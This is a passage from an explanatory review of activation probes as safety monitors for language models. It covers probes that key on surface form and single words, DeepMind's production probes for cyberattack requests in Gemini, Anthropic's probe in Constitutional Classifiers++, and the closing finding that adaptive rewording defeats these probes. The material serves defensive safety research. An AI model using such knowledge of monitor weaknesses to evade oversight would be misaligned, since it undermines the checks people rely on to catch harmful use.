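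Wang and colleagues tested how much of the original success required a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short phrases occur in each class. On data from the same sources as the training data, the classifiers were right between 84% and 100% of the time, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. This shows that the usual tests are too easy. The comparison covered only familiar data, so word counts might not match the probes on new datasets.

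In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests so that they kept their form but became harmless. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these requests in a different form, accuracy on two of the datasets rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned the form of harmful requests instead of their meaning. However, the rewriting was not perfectly controlled. GPT-4o was told to pick substitutes that sounded similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and some of the results were odd sentences. Rephrasing them would have fixed the odd wording as well as changing the form.

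The probes also relied on single words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in a set designed to contain alarming words. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmless and two harmful datasets, so the failure lay in what the probes had learned. Logistic regression and an MLP did no better on the rewritten requests, and probes on the first and middle layers also failed on new data. Wang and colleagues inferred that the problem is inherent in probing. But they trained each probe on only one harmless and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 requests from each, so the experiments do not show how probes trained on broader data would perform.

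### Probes in deployed models

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used broader data to train probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The training data therefore included harmless requests that looked suspicious, as well as conversations with several turns. Joshua Engels and another coauthor, Neel Nanda, had also worked on the autoencoder comparison.

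The main reason to use a probe is that it adds little computation. A second language model that checks every request can double the computation needed to run the first, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already produced.

Long inputs were the biggest problem. Probes trained on short inputs often failed when a prompt contained, for example, thousands of lines of harmless code and one harmful request. Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens (words or pieces of words). In an invented example that shows the effect, a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 2 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the combined score is above zero.

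| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, with the harmful passage | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 tokens, with the harmful passage | −0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by accident | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

Using the average score misses the harmful passage in the long prompt. Using the highest token score detects it but produces a false alarm in the last row. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens gives the right result in all three cases. The real probes also pass the activations through an MLP first, use several sets of learned weights and, in the ten-neighbour version, weight the tokens as an attention probe does. Kramár and colleagues found that methods based on a maximum worked better on long inputs than the earlier designs, but that good results on all kinds of new data also required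 varied training data. This supports the view that the failures in Wang's study came at least partly from narrow training.

The best probes classified requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to do the same, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. They also did better than the smaller Flash Lite. The accuracy measure combines missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests, so it does not directly show the share of attacks caught.

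Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. The probe's score is used alone when it is very high or very low, and uncertain cases go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. When 8% of requests were sent on to a language model, the error was lower than for either the probe or a language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

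Anthropic has tested probes for a similar purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together. The researchers compared it with two separate language models trained as classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that model's size. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

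The limit has to be this strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a detector refuses 90 of them and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will then refuse about 1,000 harmless requests, and only one refused request in twelve will be harmful.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that at this setting, the probe was nearly as hard to get past as the separate classifiers. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which makes a probe useful alongside a classifier. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, 10% get past both when they always miss the same attacks, but only 1% do when their errors are fully independent.

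These calculations assume that the attacks stay the same. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, and Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.
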